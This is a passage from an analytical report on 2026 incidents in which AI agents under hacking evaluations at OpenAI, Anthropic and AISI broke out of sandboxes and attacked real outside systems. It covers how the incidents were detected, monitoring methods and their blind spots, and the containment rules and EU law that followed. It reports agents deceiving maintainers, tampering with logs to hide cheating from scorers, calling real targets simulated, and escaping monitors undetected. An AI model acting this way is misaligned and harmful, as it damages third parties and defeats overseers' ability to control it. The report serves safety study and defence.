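The bound comes from a standard calculation. If the chance of escape in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing no escapes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 3,000 runs without an escape support a bound of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A system within that bound could still escape about five times in an evaluation of 5,000 runs. To support a bound of one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million runs without an escape.

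The calculation also assumes that the attack runs resemble real runs. It fails if the next model is more capable, if runs can share what they learn, or if the test model deliberately underperforms. Siddik says evaluations should account for this last possibility. A justified bound, such as one based on the package server's lack of an outgoing connection, can be stronger than a measured one because it doesn't depend on how many flaws an agent finds.

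Singh and colleagues add a rule for combining evidence, under which a claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. The table's claim of no egress, for example, needs evidence about the virtual machine, the package server and the target machines. If staff tested the first two thoroughly but never checked the targets, the claim is unsupported.

Siddik also recommends that, before the run, the operators record the permitted targets, limit credentials and tools to those targets, and make sure that the person running the evaluation can stop it. They should also agree who will pause the evaluation, notify victims and preserve evidence, including how the laboratory and its contractor divide these duties. During the run, they should keep network records and transcripts detailed enough to reveal a violation promptly. A written claim might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic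 and Irregular, because each company could have compared the line about egress with what it knew. Siddik based the protocol on early public accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and cautions that these accounts don't measure how much any single control would have helped.

### How each organisation found out

| Case | Start of the activity | What revealed it | When the organisation stopped it |
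|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: takeover of the package service | 26 June | An alert on 27 June, then an outage late on 4 July | 5 July |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents reached the internet | An alert on 19 July about different activity | From 19 July, after the break-in had ended |
| AISI | 25 July | An alert on 28 July | Within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic | January, in the earliest case | A review of old transcripts from 23 July | The runs had already ended |

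OpenAI's detection was better than its response. The alert on 27 June was for a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. This diagnosis was largely correct and came one day after the agents had gained administrator rights, but on-call staff still advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident only after the agents' heavy use had brought the package service down.

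OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert on 19 July came six days after the break-in had ended and concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's systems. It led investigators to the Hugging Face connection the next day. Without the attack on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

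AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, which hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted to a real project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

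However, the harmful activity had been going on since 25 July. The alert also depended partly on luck, because the agent had turned to the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had kept to ordinary web connections, which AISI permitted, general monitoring might not have picked it out. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute introduced such monitoring before resuming its highest-risk evaluations.

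Anthropic had no alert. It started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and identified three incidents the next day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent for this search because it wanted to disclose quickly and had many transcripts to cover. The search missed the fourth incident.

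Anthropic tried to contact the first three organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. The public package collection's security systems did automatically remove Mythos 5's malicious package, but Anthropic learned what the model had done only from its own review. Reviewing old transcripts can't stop an attack, though it lets victims replace stolen credentials and repair the weaknesses the agent used.

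### From an alert to a decision to stop

OpenAI's responders in June knew roughly as much about their agents as AISI's team knew an hour after its alert. One difference was that AISI's team had found an attack on a real outside project, which is much harder to explain as part of a test than what OpenAI's responders had seen. Network scanning is normal in a hacking evaluation, and the June agents' known target was a service that OpenAI owned. The outside attack probably made AISI's decision to stop easier, but a laboratory should stop before its agents attack an outside target.

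Information at OpenAI was also scattered. What one team saw in May and responders saw again in June had not reached the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

Its new response plan will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. It will also specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart needs to be defined as carefully as the power to stop an activity. If the person approving OpenAI's restart on 7 July had required evidence that no path to the internet remained, the evaluation would probably have stayed closed.

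### Reading the model's reasoning

Network monitoring shows that a machine has opened a connection but usually not why. A model's chain of thought may reveal the purpose, sometimes before the model acts. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced AI system to review another's actions and chain of thought, alongside ordinary security monitoring.

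OpenAI's monitors examine models' available reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity. They check for signs of cheating, deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards, and report what they find to security and research staff. Before July, OpenAI used such monitors mainly on its internal coding agents rather than on research workloads. It has since extended them to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

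OpenAI estimates that its present system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI doesn't give the exact time of the page, which matters for the other victims. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July. They had been on the internet since 8 July, and had taken over the Modal customer's application about 44 hours before the breach. A page 30 hours before the breach could have protected Hugging Face, but would have come too late to prevent the Modal takeover.

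The estimate also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour. It doesn't report how often the present system raises false alarms or how well it detects unfamiliar misconduct. A page alone would not have been enough either, as the response to the June alert showed.

OpenAI's coding product uses a separate system that can intervene earlier. A second model reviews risky actions before they run, and the system then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Hacking evaluations need a narrower version, because a monitor that flags the whole assignment can't help staff find the moment when an agent goes outside it. OpenAI's production filters, for example, would have flagged the agents' ordinary ExploitGym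 work as unsafe too.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's new rule addresses the hesitation of 27 June. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have called for them to pause it if the system had classed the alert as severe.

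The events of 19 July illustrate how much the rule could help. The alert came at 12:03. Agents read the 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage at 14:43, gained full control of a host at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Staff began to stop the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If notification had taken the full 30 minutes and staff had used their full half-hour to decide, they would still have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

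A rule this strict is practical only if severe alerts are rare. Suppose an evaluation has 5,000 runs of 300 turns each, and a monitor wrongly flags one turn in 10,000. It would raise 150 false alarms, or one about every 29 minutes if the evaluation took three days. A team that needed half an hour for each alarm would fall behind. The laboratory could page staff only for a few clear violations, such as a connection to an address outside the test or the use of a decoy key, and collect weaker signs for later review.

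The technical means of stopping a model also have to work. OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. It is also developing infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page. On 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all workloads using the internal research model's family, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. To stop models reliably, a laboratory needs a complete list of where they are running.

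### What monitors can miss

A monitor needs accurate records, and an agent that can reach them may be able to change them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, mainly to hide from the automatic scorer how they had obtained an answer. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors used, and it found little sign that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers. But agents that have learned to hide cheating from a scorer could use the same methods against a monitor. METR's transcripts also contained falsified tool records, so investigators need to compare the agent's own account with network logs stored where the agent has no access.

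Accurate reasoning text can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified an attack with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A monitor that looks for malicious intent could find none in such reasoning, because the agent appears to believe it is doing nothing wrong. Checking whether the target is on the permitted list avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

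An AI system's monitorability is the degree to which people can tell what it is doing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how advances in capability could weaken oversight. It introduces a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

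Monitoring a model's written reasoning relies on the model needing to write it out to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests of this need, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. If a model can plan a harmful action without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads its reasoning may find nothing. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

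AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts.

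AISI still considers monitors useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. In the same experiment, the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, which suggests that stronger barriers could make monitoring easier.

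## What laboratories and public bodies now recommend

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all rewrote their rules for testing agents in the months after July 2026. All three now treat internet access in a hacking evaluation as an exception, but they differ over who may have it and on what grounds.

| Organisation | Internet access in a hacking evaluation | When an exception is possible | Who has to follow the rule |
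|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None, direct or transitive, for high-risk code | Stored web content, for specific tasks | Its own research staff |
| Anthropic | None by default, apart from a connection to the model | If testers can reliably detect and stop actions outside the task | Its own staff, and outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards |
| AISI | None unless someone justifies it | If the test needs it, with finer controls on the connection | Its own staff |

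None of these rules is law. OpenAI and AISI can change their own rules at any time, and Anthropic's bind outside evaluators only because those evaluators want access to the models.

### OpenAI's new architecture

In its initial emergency response, OpenAI moved all code in the affected research environment into micro virtual machines, blocked every outgoing connection at first, and then removed the package service. It also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet (Virtualization Review, 2026). It later restored a more restricted way of running code and reviewed workloads one at a time before letting them resume. In late August, some workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met the new requirements.

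The lasting rules put high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still contact. The sandbox requirement also covers software that an agent could take over through its output. In the imaginary laboratory, this would include the program that opens the agent's answer to score it. A sandbox around the agent doesn't protect that program, because the laboratory itself moves the file out of the sandbox. The agents took over Hugging Face's dataset workers in this way, by uploading files for them to process.

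OpenAI designed the new network on the assumption that an agent may take over a whole cluster, and wants few or no outward paths to remain if one does. This standard is much harder to meet than keeping an agent inside its sandbox. On 19 July, agents that controlled one cluster were able to open new connections between the internet and OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI monitors traffic on the connections it still permits for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes, which an allowlist of destinations would not reveal.

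OpenAI calls this arrangement defence in depth. It also says that the "core security fundamentals" are as important as they were before the incident. Its list of them includes least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication, which are the main elements of zero trust.

A lot depends on which work counts as high-risk. The trouble in May began with an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet, a task that a laboratory classifying work by subject would probably have considered harmless. Limiting outgoing connections from all of OpenAI's research clusters to approved destinations may therefore matter as much as the outright ban. When OpenAI published its list of "changes made" in August, some were still in development, including the automated tests of whether the barriers hold.

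Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. The rewrite responds to the break-in and to the possibility that its Astra model has reached the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability. On 26 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results, remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

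### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. It paused its hacking evaluations and moved the high-risk internal ones to stronger isolation. It now has unreleased models try to break out of its virtual machines so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. It also added a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs. A search of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software. The search found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

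Anthropic had started a wider security drive in April. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, retired some shared services, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to customer data or to the files that make up its models. These are zero trust measures, though not labelled as such. Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, and in the same month one of its models was breaking into an unrelated party's systems from a contractor's environment.

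Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The sandbox may connect only to the model's interface, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. The escape attempt takes place under close human supervision with no internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

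Using the model to test its own containment makes sense, because an evaluation may give it thousands of chances to find the same weakness. A successful escape would be very informative, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence, since the model may not have tried its hardest or might try other methods in a capture-the-flag task.

Two of the practices address what went wrong in the incidents. Testers have to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents that find no legitimate route often look for another. Confirming this is easy if someone has already solved the task, but much harder for a test like ExploitGym, where some tasks may have no known solution. Prompts must also state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open.

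### Justifying access at AISI

Before July, open internet access and disabled classifiers were standard in AISI's hacking tests, and AISI says such choices were common across the field. Under the new rule, anyone who wants a connection has to justify it.

AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works, and it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Its general principle is that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Requiring a justification for a connection doesn't guarantee this, because the people who approve requests may approve most of them if they are under the same pressure to produce results as the people who make them. Anthropic's condition is easier to check because it requires testers to be able to notice and stop an agent that leaves its task.

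All three organisations decide most of an agent's access before the run begins. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks this was OpenAI's mistake, because the company relied on an assessment made at the start of the test and an agent can acquire new capabilities during a long task. Each new capability should prompt a fresh decision about which tools the agent may use and whether the task should continue, according to *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). This resembles the zero trust practice of repeating checks during a session. An agent that had just taken over its virtual machine, for example, would lose access to the package service.

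### Government advice and company policies

NIST's zero trust publications are voluntary and describe a general design for networks. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and it assumes they want the agents to behave. A laboratory that switches off safeguards and tells an agent to attack something has to adapt both sets of guidance.

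Other official advice is for potential victims. AISI points to a joint call for action by the cyber agency leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also urges organisations to make security a board responsibility and to require their suppliers to meet Cyber Essentials, a British standard for basic protections. EU financial regulators have told firms to act quickly on cyber risks from advanced AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. This advice wouldn't have contained any of the agents, but it might have protected some of their targets. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on credentials whose owners had left them in public.

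The laboratories' own safety frameworks are voluntary as well. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached its third version in February, as voluntary. Publishing a policy lets outsiders compare a company's actions with its commitments, but the company can change those commitments.

### The EU's rules and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address large-scale risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, notes that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request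 for information or blocking an evaluation, and that companies based in the US are not exempt.

A separate, voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

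The Commission's first use of its new powers concerns containment. On 9 October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had sent requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape. No laboratory can honestly answer with an unqualified yes, but one could instead submit a containment claim of the kind Siddik proposes.

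Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

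The companies may have a defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. Their reading fits the wording well, since the incidents happened during tests and most of the agents ran models that were not yet on sale. There is also a practical argument for it, since a company that risked large fines for testing an unreleased model might test less, or be slower to report what it found.

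The opposing view is that the exemption protects research, and that a model which breaks into another company's servers has effects well outside research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The exemption's wording leaves some room for this, because "before they are placed on the market" is an odd description of a model its developer never meant to release, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The remaining agents in that attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the case may depend on whether Sol was on the market at the time. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

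If the companies' reading prevails, the Act's coverage of containment will be most limited before a model's release, when the laboratory knows least about it. Developers testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off would then mainly follow their own rules.

### Realism against isolation

The argument for an open connection is that a sealed test may understate what a model can do. Human attackers download tools and look up known flaws, so an agent that can do neither may fail in testing at an attack it could carry out for a criminal. Too low a score could lead a developer to release the model with weak safeguards, which might harm far more people than the 2026 incidents did.

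Open access can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. AISI says its agents' deception of real people is exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That deception probably wouldn't have appeared in a sealed cyber range with no maintainers to deceive. A laboratory can add simulated people, but the model may suspect that they aren't real.

The main argument for isolation, however, is that the people AISI's agents deceived had not agreed to take part in a test. An open connection can also spoil the measurement it is supposed to improve. OpenAI's agents used the internet to look for answers and for ways to satisfy the scorer. A flag obtained this way is very weak evidence that the model can exploit software.

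A laboratory could measure how much realism a sealed test loses by running the same tasks with a fixed copy of common tools and then with a filtered, read-only connection. If a model solved 60 out of 100 tasks with the copy and 62 with the connection, the connection would hardly be worth the risk. If it solved 40 with the copy and 70 with the connection, the sealed test would be misleading, and the laboratory could use the logs to identify which resources to add to the copy. Testing a fully open connection as well would complete the comparison, but it would bring back the original danger unless the laboratory used a much weaker model, whose results might not apply to a stronger one.

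In July, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. A month later, it adopted a compromise that allows internet access where testers can reliably catch an agent that goes out of bounds. Their ability to do so depends on the type of monitor. When Anthropic tried several monitors on its incidents, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on reasoning that described the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. The compromise is therefore safer if the internet connection is tightly restricted from the start, so that an agent the monitor misses can do less damage.

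### Infrastructure or the models

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, and alignment is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. By the end of August, Anthropic blamed both kinds of failure. It still believes that working isolation would have prevented every incident, so the two accounts differ partly over what counts as the cause.

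OpenAI found that ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which is the most striking evidence that the set-up matters most. It reports a similar reduction with the harness and prompt of Codex, its coding product, but calls those experiments preliminary.

The value of a hundredfold reduction depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI doesn't give. If a model attacked the infrastructure in 20% of its runs, an evaluation of 5,000 runs would contain 1,000 attacks without the production set-up and 10 with it. Even 10 could be too many if agents can leave what they learn for later runs.

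The finding also supports the other side. The prompt can only work by changing what the model attempts, because it doesn't block any action. The underlying tendency was there whenever the prompt was missing, and developers have to expect the prompt to be missing because tests of a model's full abilities leave it out.

Tests of different models in the same environment suggest that the choice of model matters. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took almost all the unsanctioned actions, while five other models with the same open connection took none. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident with a task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

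Training appears to be one source of the difference. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked both internal and outside systems. The version from before this training misbehaved less. This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding cheating can produce the behaviour, although the simulations were artificial and the training was much worse than normal. It is also consistent with OpenAI's finding that cheating increased during the training that contributed to its own incident.

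In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that Mythos 5 had correctly concluded what harm it would do, then found reasons to disregard that conclusion. The office also complained that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company would have caught the incidents on its own. Such a letter can embarrass a company but doesn't oblige it to change anything.

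Some critics dispute OpenAI's explanation that the July attack came from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. They argue that these events were connected. Developers deliberately train models to be persistent, and a persistent model that faces an impossible task will look for help, which is how the message board began. The critics also doubt that any developer can keep faulty tasks out of training, and Anthropic's experience supports them. When it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings. On this view, repairing individual loopholes does not stop a model from looking for more, and a sound plan has to work even when people keep making ordinary mistakes.

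Besides repairing loopholes, OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken, to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their permissions over long tasks. It also acknowledges that the next incident may look different. The critics welcome most of these steps but expect them to delay the problem only for a limited time. They are right that the causes are connected, which makes a repeat more likely than the word "rare" implies. It is much less certain whether this kind of training will keep working as models become more capable, and the incident doesn't provide enough evidence to tell.

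Anthropic's findings suggest that developers can reduce biased reasoning. The company found that it had generally declined across its production models, and that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 showed the least of it in a new test. More alignment training also reduced it, which may explain part of the improvement.

But the same two models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in the simulated incident. Anthropic is cautious about applying that result to real systems, because the models acted only after stating, correctly, that nothing was real. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might persuade themselves that it isn't real either, as Mythos 5 did.

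Anthropic regards secure infrastructure as one necessary layer among several and wants its models to behave well when the other layers fail. A laboratory can reasonably count a model's restraint as a layer if it has measured that restraint under the conditions of the planned test, without the classifiers or the production prompt. Even then, a model that crossed a boundary in 3% of its runs would do so 150 times in an evaluation of 5,000 runs, and the network would have to stop it every time.
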